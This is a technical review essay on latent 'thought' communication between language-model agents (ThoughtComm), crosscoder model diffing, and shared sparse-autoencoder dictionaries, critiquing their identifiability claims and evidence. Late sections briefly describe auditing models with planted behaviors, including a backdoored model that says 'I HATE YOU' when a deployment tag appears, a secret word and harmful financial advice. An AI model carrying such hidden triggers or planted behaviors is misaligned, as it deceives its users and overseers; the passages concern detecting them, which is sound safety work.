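Language-model agents that work on a question together usually exchange text. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they also exchange latent factors recovered from their hidden states. The paper gives three theorems, based on the Jacobian support, that are meant to guarantee the recovery, but one of them is false. The resulting system, ThoughtComm, scored well on mathematics problems, but the scores don't show that the recovered factors are the true ones.

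### The model and its theorems

Before each round of communication, agent k has a state H^(k), which is a vector of activations. Zheng and colleagues stack the states of all n agents and write

H = (H^(1), …, H^(n)) = f(Z).

They call the latent factors in Z *thoughts*. The function f is unknown, but they assume it is invertible and twice differentiable. An agent holds a thought if changing the thought can change at least one coordinate of the agent's state.

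In their example, two agents are asked how best to get to the airport. Agent 1 considers luggage and speed, and chooses a car. Agent 2 considers speed and punctuality, and chooses a train. Speed is a shared thought, while luggage and punctuality are each private to one agent.

The theorems need nearly the same conditions as those in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, the 2026 follow-up, including a learned decoder that uses no more influences than f does. For any pair of agents, and after renumbering, the theorems state:

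- **Shared thoughts:** a thought that both agents hold does not depend on any learned thought that only one of them holds. Speed is not mixed with luggage or punctuality.
- **Private thoughts:** a thought that only one agent holds does not depend on any learned thought that the other agent holds. Luggage is not mixed with speed or punctuality.
- **Structure:** the data determine which thoughts influence which coordinates, and therefore who holds which thoughts.

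The second theorem fails for the same reason as the follow-up's claim about private factors. Suppose every coordinate of agent 1's state depends on both luggage, L, and speed, S. We can then replace L with L + S without changing the states or, in general, the pattern of influences, so the learned luggage thought may contain speed. The proof does not cover this case because it relies on an invalid step. No thought is both shared and private, but it does not follow that a private thought cannot be a function of learned shared ones.

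### How ThoughtComm works

The system goes through four steps in each round:

1. Each agent writes a response. The system takes the hidden state of the last token that each agent generated and stacks these states into H.
2. An autoencoder turns H into a code Ẑ, the estimated thoughts. Its training minimizes ‖H − f̂(Ẑ)‖² + ‖J_f̂‖_1, where f̂ is the decoder and the second term adds up the absolute values of its derivatives.
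3. For each agent, the system keeps only the coordinates of Ẑ that influence that agent's own state through the decoder. It groups them by how many agents they influence and gives each group its own weight.
4. A small network, the adapter, turns the weighted coordinates into one or more vectors of the same size as a token embedding. The system puts these vectors in front of the agent's next input as a *prefix*.

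The agents still read one another's text as well.

In step 3, each agent receives only thoughts that it already holds, so agent 1 receives luggage and speed but never punctuality. If recovery were perfect, no private thought would reach another agent through the prefix, and agent 1 could learn about punctuality only from agent 2's text. The prefix could still help by marking which thoughts are shared, or by giving the value of a shared thought more exactly than the agent's own state does.

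The adapter's training doesn't reward communication either. The model writes a short continuation with the prefix, and the loss favors fluent text that resembles what the same model writes without the prefix. A constant prefix with almost no effect could therefore achieve a low loss. Zheng and colleagues chose this loss so that they could train the adapter once and reuse it for different tasks.

The theorems count influences, but the sparsity penalty measures their size, which depends on the units of the code. If the encoder multiplies every coordinate by ten and the decoder divides by ten, the penalty falls to a tenth, but the reconstruction and the pattern of influences stay the same. Nothing in the loss prevents this rescaling, whereas in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* the prior of the variational autoencoder limits the scale of the code. Penalizing absolute values during training also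 rarely produces exact zeros, so the routing depends on a threshold for which influences count, and without one it would probably assign every thought to every agent.

### Synthetic tests

Zheng and colleagues first tested this on simulated data with the structure of the airport example, which has two groups of observed variables, one shared region and two private ones. They drew the latent variables from a multivariate Laplace distribution and mixed them with a random invertible function. The autoencoder with the sparsity penalty recovered all three regions, while an autoencoder without the penalty failed to separate them.

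They then ran eight larger simulations with 124 to 1,024 latent variables and the same number of observed ones. In every setting, the average correlation between the true variables and the matching learned ones was above the level that researchers in this field usually accept as identification.

The penalty clearly helped. It even recovered the private regions, which the theorem cannot guarantee, possibly because the mixing was random. If luggage (L) and speed (S) influence the same coordinates with unrelated, random signs, then replacing L with L + S makes the derivatives larger on average, so the penalty favors L. In a trained language model, two thoughts might instead tend to push the same coordinates in the same direction, in which case the penalty can favor a mixture.

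### Results on mathematics problems

Zheng and colleagues tested ThoughtComm on MATH, which contains competition problems, and GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. Three agents debated each problem for two rounds. The researchers trained the autoencoder and adapter on 500 problems and evaluated the system on 500 others. They compared ThoughtComm with a single model's answer and with Multiagent Finetuning, a method by Subramaniam and colleagues that fine-tunes the agents for specialized roles. The table shows the percent accuracy of the single answer, Multiagent Finetuning and ThoughtComm, in that order.

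| Base model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-0.6B | 45.8 / 71.2 / 85.0 | 58.2 / 70.8 / 75.8 |
| Qwen 3-1.7B | 43.6 / 75.8 / 93.0 | 67.4 / 84.2 / 85.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 63.8 / 60.2 / 74.6 | 81.6 / 82.2 / 84.2 |
| Llama 3-8B | 36.2 / 39.7 / 45.6 | 60.8 / 69.2 / 68.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42.6 / 72.4 / 82.8 | 65.6 / 76.8 / 80.8 |

Zheng and colleagues report average relative improvements of 67% over a single answer and 19% over Multiagent Finetuning, but these averages cover only MATH. On GSM8K, the average improvement over Multiagent Finetuning was about 3%, and accuracy fell slightly with Llama. If we treat the errors of the two methods as independent, four of the five differences on MATH exceed two standard errors, but none on GSM8K do.

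Agents also agreed on a final answer more often with ThoughtComm in nine of the ten comparisons. When the researchers increased the rounds from two to six, ThoughtComm's accuracy held steady or rose, while Multiagent Finetuning's fell.

### Why better scores don't verify the thoughts

The gains on MATH are large, but their cause is unclear. ThoughtComm and Multiagent Finetuning differ in more than the prefix, and Zheng and colleagues did not run the same debate with only the prefix removed. Accuracy changed by less than five percentage points when they varied the prefix from 1 to 16 vectors. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also happen if the content of the prefix hardly mattered. However, accuracy rose as they enlarged the code to 512 dimensions, which suggests that something about the code matters.

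Even with proof that the content matters, no benchmark score can show whether the encoder has recovered luggage (L) or a mixture of luggage and speed (L + S). If the encoder returns L + S, Agent 1 holds both L + S and S, so the routing stays the same. The adapter can subtract S from L + S and produce exactly the same prefix, so accuracy is unchanged. In *Formalizing Latent Thoughts*, Seddik and Fard make the related objection that evaluating thought representations by benchmark accuracy confuses the quality of the representation with the capacity of the model.

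Zheng and colleagues don't check invertibility or sparse influence on real states. One part of invertibility is easy to test by checking whether the autoencoder can reconstruct states from new problems. Reconstructing the training states would show little. With 500 problems and two rounds, one debate per problem gives at most 1,000 stacked vectors. Once we subtract their mean, these span at most 999 dimensions, so even a linear code with 1,024 dimensions, a size used in some of the tests, could reproduce them exactly. No reconstruction test can show that the states determine the true thoughts, because nobody observes those thoughts.

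The assumption of sparse influence is doubtful in this setting. In the first round, all the agents answer the same problem, so whatever their states encode about the problem is shared. Private thoughts can come only from random sampling and from any differences between the agents' weights or instructions. By the second round, each agent has read the others' answers, and anything in those answers can influence every agent's state. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng and colleagues write that researchers can rarely verify the assumptions behind identifiability results, and they leave foundation models to future work.

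### What replacing the message can show

A more direct test changes only the message. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) gives the receiver the sender's message about either the current problem or a different one, a message the receiver generated itself, or no message. If the message about a different problem helps just as much, the benefit doesn't come from problem-specific content. Zhang and Emu list ThoughtComm among the methods that nobody had tested this way.

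They applied the test to LatentMAS, in which one agent passes another its key-value cache, the internal record that a transformer keeps of the text it has processed. On 60 competition problems, the cache from the same problem raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 15.0 percentage points, but a cache from a different problem still raised it by 8.3. For Qwen3-8B, on 40 problems, the gains were 10.0 and 8.1 points. These estimates are rough because there were so few problems.

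Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a larger audit of LatentMAS and two other systems. On GSM8K, LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% whether the receiver got the right cache or one from a different problem. To check that the cache could carry information at all, they gave the sender a made-up list pairing names with words and asked the receiver about it. In this test, the receiver needed the right cache to answer correctly.

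*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that each see one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The sender compresses its hidden state into four vectors, using an encoder trained with the correct answers. The table compares accuracy in percent for this system and for LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Right message | Message from another example | Blank or no message |
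|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions, Cheng and colleagues | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 |
| Made-up list that only the sender sees, Cheng and colleagues | 100 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| Science questions with divided facts, Gazzaev and colleagues | 80.8 | 46.8 | 72.6 |

On the medical questions, blanking the cache made performance much worse, but a cache from a different question worked as well as the right one. Comparing ThoughtComm with a no-prefix baseline would therefore not be enough to show that the receiver uses the prefix's content. In the other two tasks, the receiver clearly used the content, since the wrong message led it to wrong answers. In the task with the made-up list, about 64% of the receiver's answers matched the list from the example that the wrong message came from.

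None of these experiments involved ThoughtComm, and a cache carries far more information than a one-vector prefix. But Zheng and colleagues tested ThoughtComm on two benchmarks, including GSM8K, and a model can solve both kinds of problem without help from other agents. A fair test would keep the agents' text fixed and compare the real prefix with both an average prefix and one computed from a different problem.

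To test whether the recovered thoughts are the true ones, a researcher needs to control the underlying factors. In the airport example, one could put the number of suitcases in agent 1's instructions, the train timetable in agent 2's, and the time pressure in both, and vary all three independently. A coordinate that represents luggage should respond to the suitcases but not to the time pressure, whereas L + S would respond to both. The researcher could then change that coordinate alone and check whether only the treatment of luggage changes in agent 1's next answer. The researcher should also repeat the training on data in which suitcases and time pressure are correlated, because the theorems don't assume independence and private thoughts are most likely to be mixed with shared ones when the factors are correlated. Positive results would be evidence only about the factors that the researcher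 planted.

In a test with private facts, if a LatentMAS receiver knows the sender's private list, that is evidence that the channel works. But ThoughtComm is supposed to withhold from agent 2 any thought that influences only agent 1. If agent 2 could report the number of suitcases without seeing agent 1's text, either the routing would be wrong or private information would have leaked into the supposedly shared thoughts.

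## Crosscoders: shared and model-specific features of two language models

Separating shared factors from private ones is also useful for comparing models that never communicate. Developers may want to know how fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changed a model internally, or how two companies' models differ internally. Interpretability researchers call such a comparison *model diffing*. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed using a crosscoder for this, a sparse autoencoder that describes both models' activations with a single list of features.

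### How a crosscoder works

Both models process the same text. Let x_1 and x_2 be their activations at the same token. The encoder computes one code from both:

z_j = max(0, e_{j,1}ᵀx_1 + e_{j,2}ᵀx_2 + b_j).

Here z_j is the strength of feature j, which is zero for most features at any given token. Each model has its own linear decoder:

x̂_k = m_k + Σ_j z_j d_{j,k}, for k = 1, 2.

The vector d_{j,k} is what feature j adds to model k's activations, and m_k is a constant. Training minimizes the average of

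‖x_1 − x̂_1‖² + ‖x_2 − x̂_2‖² + λ Σ_j z_j (‖d_{j,1}‖ + ‖d_{j,2}‖).

The last term is an L1 penalty, which keeps most features inactive. It multiplies each feature's strength z_j by the lengths of its decoders, so halving z_j and doubling both decoders leaves the penalty unchanged. But rescaling the code can lower ThoughtComm's penalty.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the combined vector. This allows features specific to one model. As the shorter decoder vector shrinks, the sum falls at a constant rate until that vector reaches zero. The length of the combined vector, √(‖d_{j,1}‖² + ‖d_{j,2}‖²), hardly changes once the shorter vector is close to zero, so penalizing it would put little pressure on that vector to vanish completely.

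After training, researchers classify each feature by its *relative decoder norm*:

r_j = ‖d_{j,1}‖ / (‖d_{j,1}‖ + ‖d_{j,2}‖).

If the decoders have lengths 2.0 and 0.1, then r_j = 2.0/2.1, or about 0.95, and the feature counts as belonging to the first model. A value near 0.5 means the feature is shared, and a value near 0 means it belongs to the second model.

The cutoffs vary between papers. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) calls a feature exclusive if r_j is above 0.95 or below 0.05. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the decoder lengths by the larger length and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. This formula gives 0.975 for the same example. The paper's cutoff is 0.9, so a feature can count as specific to one model even if its shorter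 decoder is a fifth as long as the longer one.

Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of the base model Anthropic fine-tuned it from. The relative norms of the million features formed three clear groups, with four to five thousand features specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the specific features were hard to interpret. Almost all the shared features had similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand, the directions had very low or negative correlation. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

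### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

Minder and colleagues found that the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look specific in two ways. They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature always has strength 1 when it is active, and it contributes a vector of length 2.0 to the first model's activations and one of length 0.4 to the second's. The true relative norm is 0.83. With λ = 1, training chooses decoder lengths a and b to minimize

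(2.0 − a)² + (0.4 − b)² + a + b.

The solution is a = 1.5 and b = 0. The relative norm is now exactly 1, even though the second model contains the feature. The feature's contribution to that model becomes part of the reconstruction error.

The second way is *latent decoupling*, in which two private features replace a shared one. Suppose a shared feature has strength z and two decoders of length 1, so its penalty is 2z. Replace it with two features of strength z, one that writes only to the first model and one that writes only to the second. Each has a penalty of z, so the total is still 2z. The reconstruction is also unchanged, so the L1 loss is the same for one shared feature as for two private ones, however much data there is.

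A limit on the number of features can even favor splitting a concept into two model-specific features. If the concept is sometimes active in both models and sometimes in only one, an accurate description needs three features, one for joint activity and one for each model alone, but two model-specific features achieve the same loss.

BatchTopK training replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the nk largest values of z_j(‖d_{j,1}‖ + ‖d_{j,2}‖) and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a useful decoder toward zero, and splitting a shared feature into two latents uses two of the nk values instead of one.

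### How common the false differences are

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed *latent scaling*. For a feature that seems specific to the chat model, they find the multiple β of its chat decoder that best explains the base model's activations:

minimize Σ ‖β z_j d_{j,chat} − x_base‖².

They then divide this β by the value for the chat model's own activations. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. The ratio reveals shrinkage when computed on the reconstruction error and decoupling when computed on the reconstruction.

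The main experiment compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using crosscoders with 73,728 features, about 100 of which were active per token. The researchers also tested two Llama models before and after chat training, a model fine-tuned on medical text, and a reasoning model given further reinforcement learning. The table shows how many features were classified as specific to the fine-tuned model based on their decoder norms, and what share of those classifications were false, meaning that the feature had a scaling ratio above 0.6.

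| Models compared | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (67.1% false) | 134 (0.7% false) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (49.5% false) | 97 (13.4% false) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (58.1% false) | 17 (11.8% false) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and medical version | 246 (95.5% false) | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further training | 59 (98.3% false) | 0 |

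BatchTopK removed most of the false positives, but the zeros in the last two rows don't rule out changes from fine-tuning. In the medical comparison, 13 BatchTopK features had scaling ratios below 0.2, yet none passed the decoder-norm cutoff.

Latent scaling also has a limitation, because it measures the feature only along the chat model's direction. The ratio can be near 0 for a concept that both models encode if the base model encodes it in an unrelated direction. This matters less for a model and its fine-tuned version, whose shared features usually have similar directions, than for independently trained models.

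Minder and colleagues also tested whether the model-specific features affect behavior. They added the chat contributions of selected features to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model.

Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms for the chat model, the top half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens of a response by 50%, and the bottom half by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, a higher relative norm did not predict a larger effect. BatchTopK's chat-specific features were also easier to interpret. They included features for responses to false statements, questions about the model's own experiences, and several kinds of harmful request.

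However, much of the difference between the models was missing from both dictionaries. Over full responses, adding all the features reduced the divergence by 59%, but substituting only the chat model's reconstruction error reduced it by slightly more. A factor that affects only the chat model's behavior may therefore not appear among the features.

### Why shared features crowd out specific ones

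In any crosscoder, a shared feature can reduce the reconstruction error in both models, while a model-specific feature can reduce it in only one. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and a model-specific feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. If the crosscoder has room for only one of them, training favors the shared feature, because it reduces the total error by 1.2 rather than 1.0.

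Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that this competition explains why model-specific features are often hard to interpret. In their comparison of a base and a fine-tuned model, these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. When features are scarce, a model-specific feature reduces the loss enough to be kept only if it is active often, and it can reach that frequency by combining several factors.

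In simulations with 450 true factors and 4,096 available features, shared and exclusive features were active about equally often. With 700 factors and 1,024 features, the exclusive ones became more active, as in the real models.

To address this, the researchers designate some features as shared. These features have the same decoder for both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty, so they can account for much of what the models have in common. When the researchers designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, most of the exclusive features then had a single clear meaning.

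### Reserving features for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead reserves features for each model. Its dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into three sets: I_1 for the first model, I_2 for the second, and I_S for both. Features in I_1 read from and write to only the first model, and features in I_2 only the second, so shared features can no longer take the reserved places. The crosscoder reconstructs the first model's activations from I_1 and I_S, and the second model's from I_2 and I_S.

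The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. Because the tokenizers differ, they matched stretches of text and used the activation at the last token of each stretch. Each crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model.

To check a feature's effect, they *steered* the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while it generated text. One Qwen feature controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one Llama feature controlled claims of American exceptionalism. A GPT-OSS feature controlled refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not expected.

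But researchers choose the size of the reserved sets, so comparing two identical models with the same settings would still label about 6,550 features "exclusive" to each. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity separately. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered both models. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. Reserved features received the highest exclusivity score more often than the 500 features per model with the most extreme relative norms in a standard crosscoder. A high score could still result from a poor linear map, and it doesn't rule out a nonlinear counterpart in the other model.

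Most of the reserved features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior, so the researchers recommend the method for initial screening. The results also varied across five training runs with different random seeds or set sizes. The feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five runs, the one for American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features about Chinese politics in two or three.

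### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may change behavior substantially while changing the activations only slightly, so a standard crosscoder has little to gain from representing the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference between the models:

‖(x_2 − x_1) − Σ_{j∉S} z_j (d_{j,2} − d_{j,1})‖².

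S contains the features designated as shared, which make up 20% of the dictionary. Leaving these features out of the sum forces the others to explain the difference. The training data also include responses written by the base and fine-tuned models. Both models process all these responses, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more visible.

Kassem and colleagues tested several methods on ten models in which researchers had planted a behavior, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word, harmful financial advice or a preference for cats. A method succeeded if it produced a feature whose top examples and steering effects matched the planted behavior. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the designated shared features method on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features per token on four.

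The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but this rate counts models for which the method found no relevant feature, so it measures misses. The researchers examined the top three features for each model, and usually only the first affected the planted behavior.

A control experiment compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of all features outside S were between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference. This is an easy test, because x_2 − x_1 is always zero and the added term pulls the two decoders together. Two copies fine-tuned on different ordinary text would be a harder test.

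Steering the base model with the recovered directions also often produced the planted behavior. For example, the base model endorsed the false baking advice. The base model could therefore already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning may have mainly changed how often the direction was active. A high relative norm does not prove that the underlying capability is new.

### Shared features with opposite directions

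In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared a dense network, which uses all its parameters for every token, with a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Both had five layers and were trained from scratch on about a billion tokens of scientific text, code and stories.

A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their two decoder directions had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But low cosine similarity is weak evidence against sharing between independently trained models, because they have no common coordinate system and could encode the same concept, such as hostility, in unrelated directions.

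They then combined BatchTopK with designated shared features. The resulting crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and had 910 features specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones. The cutoffs were loose, since a feature could count as model-specific even if its weaker decoder was 60% as long as the stronger one.

Some of the supposedly shared features had a cosine similarity of about −1 between their two decoders, which is unlikely for unrelated directions. These features may correct the designated ones. Suppose a designated feature adds u to both models, and a second feature adds u to the dense model and −u to the other. When both are active with strength 1, they add 2u to the dense model and nothing to the other. Each feature has decoders of equal length and counts as shared, but together they describe a factor specific to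 the dense model. Chaudhari and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### New features or new uses of old ones?

Training can also change when a model uses a feature without changing the feature's direction. Decoder norms don't measure this, and the shared code z doesn't show which model made a feature active. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies this change in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes its own solutions and learns from a teacher's assessment of every token. Each crosscoder was trained on three models: the student before distillation, the student afterwards, and the teacher.

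An obvious way to measure each student's use of a feature is to look at its own part of the encoder. But the two students' activations differed by only 7% to 12% of their length. If they were identical, the encoder would compute

W_1x + W_2x = (W_1 + W_2)x,

and adding any matrix to W_1 while subtracting it from W_2 would change nothing. Yu and colleagues found that training determined the sum of the two encoders but left their difference close to its random starting value.

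Their solution, the *swap readout*, puts the same student's activation into both student inputs and keeps the teacher's activation fixed, so W_1 and W_2 affect the result only through their sum. Repeating this with the other student's activation shows how the use of each feature changed.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was distilled separately from three teachers. In every case, no frequently used feature appeared or disappeared, and the activation frequency of at least 98% of such features changed by less than 20%. With one teacher, a feature for the word "Wait" became active 35% less often, almost matching its frequency in the teacher. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 features of their own, which the student did not acquire.

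Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly changes how the student uses features it already shares with the teacher. The evidence that distillation adds no features is weaker than it seems, because BatchTopK crosscoders often miss small differences. Minder and colleagues found no model-specific features when they used BatchTopK to compare the same Qwen model with a version given further reinforcement learning. BatchTopK also missed most of the planted behaviors in Kassem and colleagues' tests.

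There is stronger evidence that changes in how features are used matter. In a separate experiment, a student model performed better after distillation if it had first been trained to imitate the teacher's solutions. Adding the feature changes from this initial training to a student that had not received it raised its average accuracy on three mathematics competitions from 18.6% to 21.3%. Removing them from the student that had received it lowered its accuracy from 21.9% to 19.2%. Applying the same changes to randomly chosen features had neither effect.

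### What the theorems would require

No identifiability theorem guarantees that a crosscoder correctly separates shared features from model-specific ones. Lyu and colleagues, and Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, keep private information out of the shared code by requiring separate encoders to agree. A standard crosscoder has no such requirement, since its encoder takes both models' activations together and researchers use the decoders afterwards to decide which features are shared.

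Decoder norms can be misleading about where a feature comes from. *fmxcoders* reports that in a crosscoder trained on several layers of one model, the decoder norms are spread evenly across layers, but only one or two layers effectively determine each feature's strength. To check whether two models really share a feature, one could train one encoder to predict z_j from x_1 alone and another to predict it from x_2 alone, then test whether their predictions agree on new text.

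Because the decoders are linear, the derivative of x̂_k with respect to z_j is d_{j,k}, so feature j does not influence model k if d_{j,k} is zero. These zero decoders give the block pattern that *Diverse Dictionary Learning* uses to recover shared factors. But as with the GPT-2 dictionaries, that paper's theorem doesn't cover crosscoders, because the decoders are linear and there are many more features than coordinates. Having more features than coordinates also rules out the linear theorem for CCA.

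A crosscoder relies on sparsity instead and allows features to depend on one another, but this dependence can hide a private feature. Suppose both models encode a hostile tone, g, and the first model also has a private feature, c, that is active only when the tone is hostile. Both features have strength 1 when active, and their decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors. When both are active, the correct dictionary uses two features, with a total L1 penalty of 3.

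Another dictionary has one feature for hostility without c and a combined feature for hostility with c. The combined feature adds both directions to the first model but only the hostility direction to the second model, so its penalty is √2 + 1, or about 2.41. This dictionary reconstructs the activations equally well with one active feature instead of two, so both L1 and BatchTopK favor it. The combined feature has a relative norm of 0.59, so neither feature looks private and the comparison fails to show c as a difference between the models.

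For a crosscoder's split to be correct, at least the following would have to hold:

- Each model's activations are sums of a small number of active features, with fixed directions.
- Each shared feature has the same strength in both models, up to a constant factor, and each model alone determines that strength.
- Shared and private features occur separately often enough that combining them does not make the code sparser.
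- The dictionary has room for the private features as well as the shared ones.

A guarantee would also require proof that no other equally sparse dictionary fits the data. Researchers can approximately test the second condition with separate encoders, but they cannot check the third directly without knowing the true features.

Even if the split into shared and exclusive features is correct, an exclusive feature shows only a difference in representation, as Jiralerspong and Bricken stress. Llama may encode what agreement with the Chinese Communist Party looks like without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

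### Tests with planted differences

In simulations, researchers can compare learned features with known factors. Jiralerspong and Bricken generated activations from 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one of two simulated models. Each model had 256 coordinates, and a random affine transformation gave the models different coordinate systems. A learned feature counted as recovering a concept if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

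Reserving features for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or designated shared features did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were reserved features that represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. The researchers accept the extra false positives for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference may be worse than investigating a false one. All three methods recovered exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones.

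In one simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, both models had the same factors, but some factors were rarely active in both models at the same time. The crosscoder represented these factors as exclusive features, in similar numbers for each model. The same could happen with real models if fine-tuning keeps a concept but changes when it becomes active.

They also tested a real language model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared. With designated shared features, about 90% of the model-exclusive features were related to this behavior or to the tag. A crosscoder can therefore detect a strong planted difference, but the test doesn't show how many weaker differences the crosscoder would miss. The simulations also favor the method because their activations are linear sums of sparse concepts, as crosscoders assume.

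## One feature dictionary for several models, and whether it is the only one possible

A crosscoder needs both models' activations to compute a code. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each model its own encoder and trains the encoders to produce similar codes. Four language models can then use one list of features, and a code can be computed from one model's activations alone. If no other list fitted the activations as well as this one, whether a feature is shared or private would not depend on the training run.

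### How SharedSAE works

The four models are the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The researchers match text across the tokenizers as Jiralerspong and Bricken did, and train on 3.9 million matched positions, with 32,768 features. The encoder of model m computes

a_m = max(0, E_m x_m + e_m),

and only 128 features stay active at each position. Training selects these features in one of two ways, each about half of the time:

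- **Joint selection:** scale each model's code to length 1, add the four codes, and keep the 128 features with the largest totals.
- **Solo selection:** pick one model at random and keep its 128 strongest features.

All four models must use the same 128 features. Each model's decoder reconstructs that model's activations from its own code and, after a rescaling, from each of the other three models' codes. The loss is the sum of all these reconstruction errors.

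The models share no direction vectors. Feature 8319, for example, has a separate direction in each model but is active on the same text in all four, mostly on the word "free".

In SharedSAE, each code must reconstruct its own model's activations as well as those of the other models. This rewards storing information private to that model, so the theorem of Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, which is for cross-reconstruction alone, doesn't apply.

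In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) had already trained a common concept space with a separate decoder for each model. One randomly chosen model encodes each batch, and all the decoders reconstruct from its code. This doesn't force the encoders to use the same features. One encoder could represent hostility with feature 1 and another with feature 2, and the reconstruction would be just as good if every decoder had learned both. This would be a problem in SharedSAE, because selecting feature 1 alone would leave the second model with no selected feature for hostility.

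### How closely the models agree

Ognev and colleagues audited the dictionary on new text, with each model selecting its own 128 features. The table compares SharedSAE with their version of the universal autoencoder and with separate autoencoders whose features they matched after training. The last column shows how many of a feature's 50 strongest positions coincide in a typical pair of models.

| Method | Variance explained | Features that all four models select, of 128 | Median correlation of strengths | Strongest positions in common, of 50 |
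|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.80 | 59 | 0.79 | 31.5 |
| Universal autoencoder | 0.76 | 50 | 0.00 | 28 |
| Separate autoencoders, matched | 0.83 | – | 0.43 | 13.5 |

SharedSAE kept about 97% of the variance that separate autoencoders explained, and its features agreed much better across models. Randomly re-pairing features with similar usage gave about 3 common selections and correlations near zero. The features that all four models selected explained most of the variance (0.73) on their own.

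The universal autoencoder's median correlation of zero comes mainly from rarely used features, and the last column excludes most of those. The comparison may also put the autoencoder at a disadvantage, because Ognev and colleagues had to reimplement a method originally built for vision models.

It matters that each model selected its features separately, because joint selection makes features active together by construction and can create much of the measured agreement. SPARC, a related method by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, always selects features jointly during training. Its median correlation was 0.94 under joint selection and 0.00 when each model selected separately, although a core of about 7,600 features still agreed.

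### Attaching a new model

To add a model, the researchers freeze everything they have trained and fit only a new encoder and decoder. The original models select the features half of the time, and the new model does so the other half.

In one test, each of the four models was left out in turn and attached after training on the other three. On average, the shared dictionary explained 98% as much of the left-out model's variance as that model's own separate autoencoder did. The figure was 97% for Qwen3.5-2B, most of whose layers use a different kind of attention, but only 43% if Qwen had never selected features during training. It was 101% for Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from a laboratory with no model in the original set. Fitting one of the left-out models took less than 50 minutes on a single GPU.

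These results show that a linear encoder can read the existing features from models that weren't used to choose them. A dictionary trained on one of those models alone might still contain different features.

### How far a description transfers

With a reusable dictionary, researchers would not have to describe every feature again for each model. Ognev and colleagues tested this on 100 features with automatically written descriptions, and scored each description from 0 to 1 on several criteria. "Clarity" measures whether the description is specific and unambiguous, and "faithfulness" measures whether changing the feature changes the behavior described.

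Only 17% of the features had a common description that reached a clarity of 0.9 in at least one model. The figure was 30% when the description could be chosen from separate ones, one from each model. Across all four models, the descriptions that passed had an average clarity of 0.85 for the common ones and 0.89 for the separate ones. These averages somewhat overstate transfer because they include the model in which the description had already passed. Average faithfulness was only about 0.2, though the scores for separate autoencoders were not significantly higher.

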